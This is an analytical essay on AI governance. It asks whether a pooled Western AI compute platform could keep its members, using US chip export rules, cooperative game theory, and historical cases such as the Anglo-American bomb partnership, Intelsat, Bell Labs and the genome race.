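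*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals around 760 H100s. OpenAI was using over 2,000 times that many at the end of 2025.

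Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or they risk losing future access to chips. BIS fears that traders will send advanced chips on from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the rule also requires licences for chips going to those countries, except when the buyer is American-owned.

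Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, is one of the companies affected. Two weeks before the rule took effect, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was trying to rent Nvidia chips from European neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It would expect a release to take 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

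This prediction assumes a complete cut-off, and it is too early to know how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. If the prediction is right, and if releasing a model every 12 months halves Moonshot's yearly progress, the square-root rule would imply that Moonshot had lost three-quarters of its inputs. The slowdown in progress could be smaller, since a company that releases models half as often may improve each one by more.

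Relying on this supply chain is also risky for the platform, because a war over Taiwan would cut off its own chips. China would probably suffer more, though. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

### A rich individual, or thousands of ordinary ones

Someone with $100 billion to spend could buy two one-gigawatt data centres and most of a third. That would be more capacity than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so one person could, in principle, own a lab as large as a recent industry leader.

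Keeping up would be much harder. If this person had matched OpenAI's compute spending from January 2026, and that spending kept tripling every year, the first year would cost $50 billion and the second $150 billion, so the money would run out after 16 months. A fortune of $500 billion would last 32 months. To continue, the individual would need customers or investors, and would then be running a company much like the others.

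Elon Musk has come closest. His company SpaceX owns the largest AI data centre in the world, but its AI division probably ranked only fifth in compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent one data centre and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Even a very rich outsider may find it more profitable to supply the leaders than to compete with them.

People who aren't rich could try to pool their computers over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the largest companies spreading a training run over several of their own data centres. When volunteers pool their computers, nobody controls the whole network, so a government would have no obvious place to intervene.

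The main technical problem is slow connections. In ordinary training, the chips share what they have learned after every step. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this problem by letting each participant train a copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps before combining the results. That cuts communication up to 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. The penalty grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and if the trend continued, a network of 10,000 would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

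Several start-ups have made this work. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers that worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes sharing their results. In December 2025, Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion parameters on the largest network of this kind that Epoch AI could find.

The biggest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI counted used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of the number used to train the largest models of the time. Covenant AI's network had about a three-hundredth of the processing power of a frontier data centre. INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a conventional model with 1.5 billion parameters. Prime Intellect used an ordinary centralised cluster for its later, more ambitious project, INTELLECT-3.

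The gap is closing, though. The compute behind training runs distributed over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, these distributed runs would catch up after about five and a half years, in 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will pool enough computing power to compete, because the organisers would have to find an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The Bitcoin network is a more optimistic comparison. Its participants own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI chips could have supported a frontier training run in 2025. But they bought that equipment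 to make money, so a volunteer AI network would have to pay its members at least as much as they could earn by renting their chips to the platform or its customers.

These networks could become important well before they approached the frontier. A run on the scale of Folding@home would use 20 times the compute that the MAGIC proposal would allow outside its consortium, without any large data centre for inspectors to find. It would have to be 50 times larger to reach the limit in Forethought's draft treaty.

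## Would contributors stay inside the platform?

An American platform could hold 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, but only while the companies that own the chips kept contributing them. Premise 2 is that rewards will keep members and attract outsiders. A platform can sustain such rewards only if the pool makes more than its members would separately, and it isn't obvious that an AI pool would.

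### When no group gains by leaving

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) explains the standard way economists analyze whether members would stay in a coalition. They assign every possible group of members a value, which is the most it could make on its own. They then look for a way to divide what the full membership makes so that no member or group could make more by leaving. A coalition with such a division is stable, and the set of all stable divisions is called the core. For some coalitions the core is empty, meaning that under any division some member or group would do better to leave.

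The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a rule for dividing the proceeds. Each member receives its marginal contribution, the amount by which the total rises when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. The rule uses an average because a member's contribution depends on who has already joined.

Suppose A, B and C hold 3, 2 and 1 units of input, and a group's value is the square of its total input. Together they make 6², or 36. A adds 9 if it arrives first, 21 if it arrives just after B, 15 if it arrives just after C, and 27 if it arrives last. There are six possible orders, and A comes first in two and last in two, so its share is (9 + 9 + 21 + 15 + 27 + 27) / 6 = 18. The same calculation gives B 12 and C 6.

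No group gains by leaving. A and B would make 25 together, but they get 30 by staying. A and C would make 16 instead of 24, B and C would make 9 instead of 18, and any contributor that left alone would lose at least half its income.

Now suppose that value is 10 times the square root of total input. The pool makes 10√6, or about 24, while the three members working alone would make about 41 in total. No division of 24 can give each member as much as it could make alone, so at least one would do better by leaving.

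| Member | Input | Alone (square) | Share of pool (square) | Alone (10 × square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 18 | 17.3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14.1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 6 | 10.0 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 36 | 41.5 (pool makes 24.5) |

If the pool's value is its total input raised to some power, the pool is stable exactly when that power is at least 1. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved more generally that in "convex" games, where a member adds more the bigger the group it joins, the Shapley value lies at the centre of the core.

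This looks bad for premise 2, because the exponent for research progress is probably below 1. But the square-root example exaggerates the temptation to leave. It adds up the output of three separate projects as though they made different things, whereas three AI labs would probably discover many of the same methods and compete for the same customers. AI also has large fixed costs, so a country with a third of the money for a frontier training run can't train a frontier model alone and has a lot to gain from joining. Google and OpenAI have less to gain because they can already afford such runs. Rewards might therefore easily keep small members in the platform but fail to keep the ones whose chips it most needs.

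The platform could also penalize leaving, for example by cutting off a leaver's supply of chips. In the square-root example, a penalty of 5.7 on any member or group that left would be just enough to hold the pool together, with A getting about 11.7, B 8.5 and C 4.3. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses the same mathematics to pay people whose work contributes to AI-generated content. It divides the payments to minimize the incentive to leave, and rejects the Shapley value because under it groups may still gain by leaving.

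The answer changes again if the main prize goes to whoever wins the race. Serrano gives the example of three players, any two of whom can win a prize of 1. If they agree to take a third each, two of them can drop the other and take half each. The excluded player can then offer one of those two 0.6 to switch sides. Every division can be undone this way, so the core, the set of stable divisions, is empty. But if one player can win alone, the only stable division gives it everything. The United States, with most of the compute, is closer to that position. Its allies' bargaining power would have to come from things it can't easily replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

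Serrano points out that the basic theory also assumes outsiders can't affect what a group makes. In an AI race they can. A lab that left the platform would earn less if the platform then beat it, and the remaining members would suffer if the lab won.

*Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (Lim, 2026) shows that paying members their marginal contribution as they join gives them a reason to wait whenever those contributions rise with the size of the group. In the squares example, C would get 1 for joining first and 11 for joining last. Lim proposes keeping an account for each member and adjusting it whenever somebody else joins. If A's account always equals its input times the current total, A starts with 9, gets 6 more when B joins and 3 more when C joins, and ends with 18 whatever the order. Shares that rise in value as the platform grows would have roughly the same effect. However,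 Lim assumes that everyone has already committed to joining eventually, which is a large part of what premise 2 needs to establish.

### Members can leave with what they have learned

The platform can count chips and money, but it would struggle to measure research. To calculate Shapley shares for 20 members, it would need to know what each of more than a million possible groups would have achieved. A single idea is hard to value because it may be useless until somebody else has a second one. Failed experiments are also hard to value, since one may save another team six months. If the platform paid only for chips and money, it would underpay the members with the best ideas.

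Sharing knowledge can also make a stable pool unstable, because members can keep what they learn when they leave. A departing company can withdraw its own chips from the platform and take copies of everyone else's ideas. Suppose that A, in the squares example, learned enough from the others to do alone what A and B could once do together. It would then make 25 by leaving, compared with 18 by staying.

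*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which agreements between two rival blocs would least improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. By that test, a platform that gave members all its research would be fragile. Giving them only finished products would make it more stable but less attractive to join.

The platform is meant in large part to slow AI development, which gives labs another reason to leave. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much compute to use for research. Each lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the paper's illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule would stretch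 this to 69 months. If the platform kept to the slower schedule, a lab that left at the start and raced at the old speed would finish more than four years ahead of it.

A contributor that left would also run a higher risk of catastrophe, which might deter it from leaving. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms can slow down without a government forcing them to. In the arrangement it describes, the trailing firm always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above a safety threshold and then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. Firms that could do this would need a platform less.

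### Would the majority drop the minority?

Small members worry instead that the platform will use their contributions and then remove them. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) studies an organiser who picks a team and can also use generative AI. The best team for the organiser isn't always stable, because once the members have decided how hard to work, the organiser can sometimes gain by removing one. On an AI platform, the AI that replaced a member would have been built partly from that member's contributions.

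Bostrom has a similar concern about investors, because a government might seize an AI company that had become enormously profitable. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by putting factories in politically important districts, but an AI company would employ few people and might be blamed for mass unemployment. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys and building data centres that run only while enough of those countries keep sending signed messages. No single country could shut the data centres down, but a large enough group could halt them until the government respected its rights.

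Tom Davidson, in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy, in a period when bigger economies grow faster. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc, stop trading with the other 49 and eventually leave them far behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. If a bare majority did this each time, only two people would remain in the bloc after seven rounds. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

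Davidson has four replies:

- People may take the risk anyway, as the leaders of coups do.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, may unite the bloc, and no smaller group inside it is likely to have an equally strong cause of its own.
- AI may let members make binding promises never to split.
- If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The government reply works well for a platform inside the United States, but an international platform would have no government above it. Ideology might hold democracies together against China, but it would do little to reassure a company. The binding promises would need something like Bostrom's keys, and members would have to trust the promises before there was an AI to make them reliable.

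Fear can also lead small countries to join. Forethought argues in its plan for an international project that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, other countries risk losing all control over it by staying out. They might accept an unfair share to avoid that.

### Paying a rival with technology

Money may not be enough to make a powerful rival give up its own project. Even if China owned a large stake in an American AI company, Bostrom notes, Washington could refuse to sell it the most advanced AI. The dividends from China's stake wouldn't make up for military weakness.

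Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal that offers technology instead. Two states, a leader and a laggard, can each pay for research, which may lead to a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery could be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and hurts the loser.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, they go back to racing. The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents to worry about, while the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research.

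A bigger lead sometimes makes a deal easier, because a hopeless laggard may give up. But if ordinary AI advances are valuable enough, even a hopeless laggard will keep researching, and then a deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

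Higher stakes can make a deal more likely, since the leader becomes more anxious to remove even a small chance of losing. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing to a quarter of its original level, no gap between the leader and its rival led to a deal.

They also find cases in which sharing technology works but paying cash does not. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap grows until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can predict this, so it never agrees. This is a problem for a platform whose safety depends on a growing lead, as in premise 5. The further it gets ahead, the less it needs to reward the countries behind it, and the less they can trust its promises. Sharing technology solves this by keeping the gap constant, but then the lead doesn't grow.

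The deal can sometimes survive even if one side can't check what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure research in practice, though they suggest that the leader could hand over everything it had produced up to a certain date. Their model has only two players, so it can't show whether dozens of platform members could keep such a deal.

One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, but insisted on help with civilian nuclear technology in return. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The treaty may not deserve all the credit, because many countries also relied on an ally's weapons for protection, and some research suggests that civilian help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb.

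### Britain and the American bomb

In 1941, a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Its report helped persuade the United States to take the idea seriously, and in October President Roosevelt proposed a coordinated or even joint project. British officials thought they were ahead and doubted that the Americans could keep secrets, so they held back. By July 1942 the American project was growing much faster. Sir John Anderson, the responsible minister, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset". In January 1943 the Americans, who no longer needed much help, sharply restricted what they told the British.

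Churchill restored the partnership through the Quebec Agreement, which he and Roosevelt signed in August 1943. The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anybody else or sharing information about it. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. Many of its best scientists then moved to North America, and about two dozen worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both sides chose to end it.

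These promises were secret, and Congress knew almost nothing about them. After Roosevelt died, American officials couldn't find their copy of the 1944 agreement. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. It banned sharing nuclear secrets with any other country and made no exception for Britain. McMahon later told Churchill there would have been no such law if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement.

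Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had already argued that Britain must have one "whatever it costs". William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Under a limited agreement in 1948, Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb and released uranium ore in exchange for some technical information. Talks about closer cooperation collapsed in 1950, after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a member of its Los Alamos team who had spied for the Soviet Union. In October 1952 Britain tested a plutonium bomb off Western Australia, seven years after the first American test.

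The partnership broke down in nearly every way that a platform might. The member that was ahead saw little reason to share, a new government didn't honour its predecessor's promises, and Britain, once excluded, used what its scientists had learned. But Britain only matched an old American achievement and never overtook the United States, so premise 2 failed in this case, though the argument's conclusion held.

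Cooperation resumed after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Congress changed the law, and the two governments signed a new defence agreement in July 1958. This fits Stafford and Trager's model fairly well, since the United States became more willing to share once Britain had shown it could make the weapons anyway. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 also made the United States more interested in scientific cooperation with its allies.

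### Intelsat

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, was much better at keeping its members. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. Members contributed capital and paid for the satellite service they used. In return they got profits, a say in decisions and free access to the technical data and inventions.

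A member's share depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which helped the United States start with 60.1 per cent of the votes. A limit on newcomers' votes kept the American share from falling below 50.5 per cent. But important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the Americans had to win over some of the Europeans. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

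Telephone calls are easy to count, so Intelsat avoided the problem of measuring research. It also paid outside companies to develop the technology. An AI platform could measure how much computing each member used, but that would reward its customers rather than its inventors.

The Europeans had few alternatives. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology. The founding agreements also ruled out separate regional systems. In the early 1970s, France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. The United States would launch them only if they didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

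By then, the members had replaced Intelsat's founding agreements. The new ones, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and allowed separate international systems. A member that wanted one had to consult Intelsat first, to make sure it wouldn't cause the organisation "significant economic harm". Intelsat could recommend against the plan but couldn't forbid it.

The Soviet Union set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat in 1971, but it stayed tiny. Forethought credits Intelsat with a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Member countries' armed forces had their own satellites, though, so even this successful pool never covered the most sensitive uses.

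Serious competition came from Intelsat's own members. Domestic systems took some of its business in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat took more in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate international systems were in America's national interest, and an American company, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite four years later. In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took over most international telephone calls between fixed points.

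Intelsat's rules against price discrimination made competition harder to survive. When it had to cut prices in rich countries to compete, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The Cold War had also ended, so the United States had less reason to use satellites to win friends in the developing world. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. An AI platform that promised poor countries cheap access could face the same problem once its richest members had alternatives.

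## Would one platform make faster progress than several rivals?

Even if its members stayed, the platform would have to use their resources well. Premise 3 is that one combined effort turns resources into progress at least as well as several rivals would. Economists have debated similar claims since at least 1943, when Joseph Schumpeter suggested that competition can discourage innovation by quickly destroying the profits from a new invention.

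### What the labs would save by merging

Rival labs repeat each other's work. Each trains its own flagship model and runs many smaller experiments to find out which methods work, without knowing which methods have already failed at other labs. If five labs merged, they could train one flagship model instead of five, tell all their researchers which methods had failed, and spend what they saved on new experiments.

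Some of those experiments could be larger than any member could run alone. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped American developers together had 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If progress rises with the square root of inputs, the merged lab would advance about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI. This probably overstates the gain from merging, because OpenAI already learns from its competitors by hiring their people, reading what they publish and studying their products.

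Pooling users' data might help too. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) describes how each Google search helps improve the search algorithm, which attracts more searches. Bing has struggled to be as attractive despite Microsoft's wealth. Conversations with chatbots can improve AI models in a similar way. But labs also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they don't need users for that.

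Merging can also make research easier to pay for. Kang, cited by Griffith and Van Reenen, studied prosecuted American cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices, and found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after the government broke them up. Kang attributes this to the cartels easing their members' shortage of money. Frontier AI is expensive enough for this to matter, although a platform with government backing could raise money without fixing prices.

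### Why a monopolist might not try as hard

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow gave a reason, now called the replacement effect, to expect a monopolist to make slower progress than competing firms. Suppose the platform earns $10 billion a year from its current model, and a better one would earn $15 billion. The platform would gain only $5 billion a year by building the better model, because its earnings would replace the old model's. A newcomer with no old model would gain the full $15 billion. If the better model cost $8 billion a year, only the newcomer would build it.

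Arrow assumed that nobody could enter the monopolist's market. Gilbert and Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist facing a possible entrant may have the stronger motive to innovate. Suppose the platform would keep earning $15 billion if it built the better model first, but if a newcomer did, the two companies would compete on price and earn $6 billion each. Being first would then be worth $9 billion to the platform and $6 billion to the newcomer.

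The more certain the platform's managers are that no outsider can catch up, the less commercial reason they have to keep improving it. People who want the platform for safety reasons may not mind, because they want it to be able to go slowly. But they want it to slow down on purpose while watching its rivals, and a complacent monopolist might slow down without deciding to and stop watching them.

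Arrow's result also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* considers a new product that sells alongside the old one, and finds that Arrow's ranking can reverse. In one of its models, a monopolist has more to gain from innovating than a firm that would have to compete with the old product's seller, provided that the new product is better. This setting seems closer to AI, where developers often keep selling older, cheaper models after releasing a stronger one.

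These arguments all assume that the platform is run for profit. A government that feared losing a war would have other reasons to keep improving its AI.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for the relationship by matching the records of 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange with their American patents from 1973 to 1994. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition in each of 17 industries by the average profit margin after the cost of capital, since firms with strong competitors can't charge much more than their costs.

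Innovation was highest in industries with margins of about 5 per cent, and lower where competition was either weaker or fiercer. A curve fitted to the data implies that an industry with a 13 per cent margin, among the least competitive in the data, would produce about 70 per cent fewer citation-weighted patents than it would with a margin of about 5 per cent.

Innovation can also affect competition, for example when a successful invention drives other firms out of business. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisation, the European single market and action against monopolies, and found nearly the same curve.

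Their explanation is that firms with equally good technology innovate to get ahead of each other, and fiercer competition makes getting ahead more valuable. But a firm that is behind has less reason to catch up if competition will wipe out its profits once it does.

The model assumes that whenever a leader advances, its follower automatically learns to copy the leader's previous technology. A leader can never be more than one step ahead, so it gains nothing by innovating again. A closed platform would try to prevent this copying. When Hashmi dropped the assumption in 2013, the model could produce a positive relationship between competition and innovation, a negative one or an inverted U, depending on how close together the firms were.

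Griffith and Van Reenen, reviewing later work, report that Hashmi also found less innovation in more competitive industries in American data. Correa re-examined the original model and found that innovation rose with competition before 1982, when the United States created a specialised patent appeals court, but found no relationship afterwards. In Spain, Beneito and colleagues found that competition increased innovation, perhaps because weak firms had to improve or go bankrupt. Swiss, Dutch, French and South African studies support the inverted U.

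Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well" and that competition helps innovation more often than it hurts. Griffith co-wrote the original paper, so she is not a neutral judge, but the review does describe the contrary results.

The leading AI labs are close in capability, and competition should speed up progress most when rivals are close. Merging the labs would remove that pressure unless an outsider was close enough to compete with them.

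### Several routes at once

Competition can also help when nobody knows which approach will work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) found that the case for parallel projects was strongest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

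*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) explains an example published by Nelson. Each prototype of a fighter plane costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish the best.

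| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because it cuts the chance of ending up with a bad design from 60 per cent to 36 per cent. Scherer added the last strategy, in which the Air Force builds another prototype only if the previous one disappoints. This strategy is the cheapest but slowest, so it would suit a platform with a secure lead better than one in a close race.

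AI research fits Nelson's conditions fairly well at the stage of small experiments, but less well once a lab is ready to train its flagship model, because the most expensive training runs probably cost over $1 billion each.

Nelson warned against being too quick to condemn "the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". But one organisation can also try several approaches. The chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the research that led to nylon, and carried five of them into further experiments. In 1942 the American atomic bomb project was supporting five ways of producing bomb material, and expected each to cost about $100 million. The order in which they seemed most promising changed several times. The centrifuge, one of the favourites in December 1941, proved too difficult, and the project cancelled its production plant within a year.

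A single platform might even run parallel projects better than rivals do. Scherer found that parallel projects become more worthwhile when teams can learn from each other as they work, which is much easier inside one organisation than between secretive companies.

Nelson's argument therefore favours rivals only if a platform would back too few approaches. Suppose four labs each have a 30 per cent chance of choosing a dead end. If they choose independently, all four will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas a platform that backs a single approach will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. But real labs don't choose independently. The leading ones have all scaled up transformers, so they might all get stuck if that approach reached a limit.

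Bureaucracy could make a platform's choices worse. A researcher whose employer rejects an idea today can take it to another lab or start a company, but a researcher on the platform would have nowhere else to take it. Managers might also become lazy without competitors. The economist John Hicks joked that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life" (quoted in Griffith and Van Reenen).

### A sewing-machine pool and a telephone monopoly

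The first patent pool in American history was the Sewing Machine Combination, which lasted from 1856 to 1877. Its members, including the manufacturer Singer, treated their patents as joint property and licensed them to other firms as a package. In theory this should have helped innovation, because sewing-machine makers had been suing each other over patents they all needed.

Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that a sewing machine patent pool seemed to discourage patenting and innovation, especially among its own members. Since a firm can patent more without inventing more, they also measured innovation by how many stitches a machine could sew per minute.

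One old industry could easily be unusual, so Lampe and Moser later studied patent pools in 20 American industries during the New Deal of the 1930s. They found that patenting fell by 16 per cent after a pool formed, according to the patent-law blog Written Description (2012).

These pools resemble the platform in that members had to share what they invented. That may have weakened their reasons to invent, which is the problem that contribution rewards would have to solve. However, the companies in the sewing-machine pool didn't combine their workshops or plan their research together, so they missed the main savings that an AI merger might bring. Their patents were also public, while an AI platform would keep its methods secret.

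The Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones, planned its research centrally. In 1950 its research arm, Bell Labs, employed about 1 per cent of the country's scientists and engineers. Its staff invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser, so a monopoly can be very inventive. But Bell was less good at using its inventions. A government investigation in the 1930s found that it used fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

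In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied the 7,820 affected patents. They counted citations in later patents to measure how much other companies built on Bell's inventions. In the journal version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) say they compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other firms.

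Other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17 per cent over five years. The rise was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies, which had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before. Bell built less on its own patents, but not by enough to cancel the gain.

None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, Bell's own industry. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing arm and refused to connect anybody else's telephones, so a competitor with free access to the technology had nobody to sell to. After the government broke up the Bell System in 1984, American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 per cent, with the growth coming from companies unconnected with Bell.

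Bell is the closest of these examples to a closed platform, although it published its patents and had a much smaller share of the relevant researchers. Watzinger and colleagues mostly show that closing off technology slows outsiders, which is consistent with premise 4. But if the platform kept its methods secret, it would also get fewer useful inventions from outside. Texas Instruments and other new companies, for example, developed the transistor in ways that helped everyone who used electronics, including Bell. The loss might be small if most of the world's AI researchers were already inside the platform.

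### The race for the human genome

Laboratories in several countries began the Human Genome Project in 1990. They aimed to read the whole sequence of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a private company, later named Celera, which planned to do it in three years for at most $300 million.

Within months the public project had moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. It then brought the draft's date forward to 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

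Celera used a method that the public project had rejected as too likely to produce errors. The public laboratories divided the genome into large sections, worked out where each one belonged, and sequenced them separately. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and used computers to put millions of short pieces back in order. Both methods produced a draft, and a single organisation might never have tried Celera's on human DNA.

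However, about a third of the sequence data in Celera's main assembly came from the public laboratories, which put their data online within a day. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's method would have failed without this data, but Celera's scientists denied this.

If the public project had kept its data private, Celera would have had to collect more data itself and would probably have taken longer. So the case supports premise 4, but it is a problem for premise 3, because the large pooled effort seems to have worked more slowly than it could have until a rival appeared. Competition was only one reason it sped up. Faster sequencing machines reached the market at about the same time, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, gave more money to its part of the project. That money was partly a response to Celera, so its effect is hard to separate from that of competition.

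### One Western project or several?

Forethought lists reasons why a single Western AGI project could be faster or slower than several, including the risk that China would respond by blockading Taiwan or by merging its own labs more efficiently. It doesn't estimate any of these effects, so it can't say whether a single project would be faster.

Forethought argues that economies of scale need not force the labs to merge. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. A single project might still be cheaper for society, but investors would have a reason to fund a second. Forethought also points out that teams inside one project may race each other, which could preserve some of the benefit of competition and some of the pressure to neglect safety.

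One of its suggestions falls between a single platform and several rivals. A central project could do only safety testing and pre-training, the most expensive stage of building a model. It would then give private companies access to models close to its best, for them to adapt and sell. This would avoid duplicating the largest training runs and still let many companies look for good uses. But the platform would be less closed, and the companies could learn a lot from what it shared.

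Other people expect more from an ecosystem of many organisations than from any central plan. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that the internet produced more innovation than any one company could have planned because its open standards let anyone build on it without permission. He wants universities, companies and governments to create a well-funded research commons, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a secretive lab.

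Konwinski accepts that the commons would have less money than the largest labs, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards methods the labs had overlooked. Celera's success gives this hope some support. The internet is a weaker precedent because its openness led to a huge variety of products, whereas overtaking the platform would require one system better than the platform's best. Many excellent applications wouldn't achieve that unless someone could combine them.

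Frequent changes in which AI lab leads, like those in the autumn of 2026, don't show that rivalry speeds up progress. Several labs could trade first place every month while each making the same discoveries separately, in which case a merged lab might have gone faster. The labs' spending on compute was also growing very quickly, which would have sped up progress under almost any arrangement. The rankings also depend on when companies choose to release their models, and labs often have stronger ones they haven't released. Settling the question would require knowing how fast the same people would have progressed if they had worked together with the same chips.

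### How inefficient could the platform afford to be?

The platform could still stay ahead if premise 3 were false, because its extra resources could make up for the waste. Suppose again that it is American, has 72 per cent of the world's inputs, and faces either a rival with 10 per cent or a united rival with the other 28 per cent. The table shows how much of its speed the platform could lose to bureaucracy, complacency or poor choices before the rival matched it. The exponent β measures how strongly progress depends on inputs.

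| β | Against a 10% rival | Against a united 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 38% |

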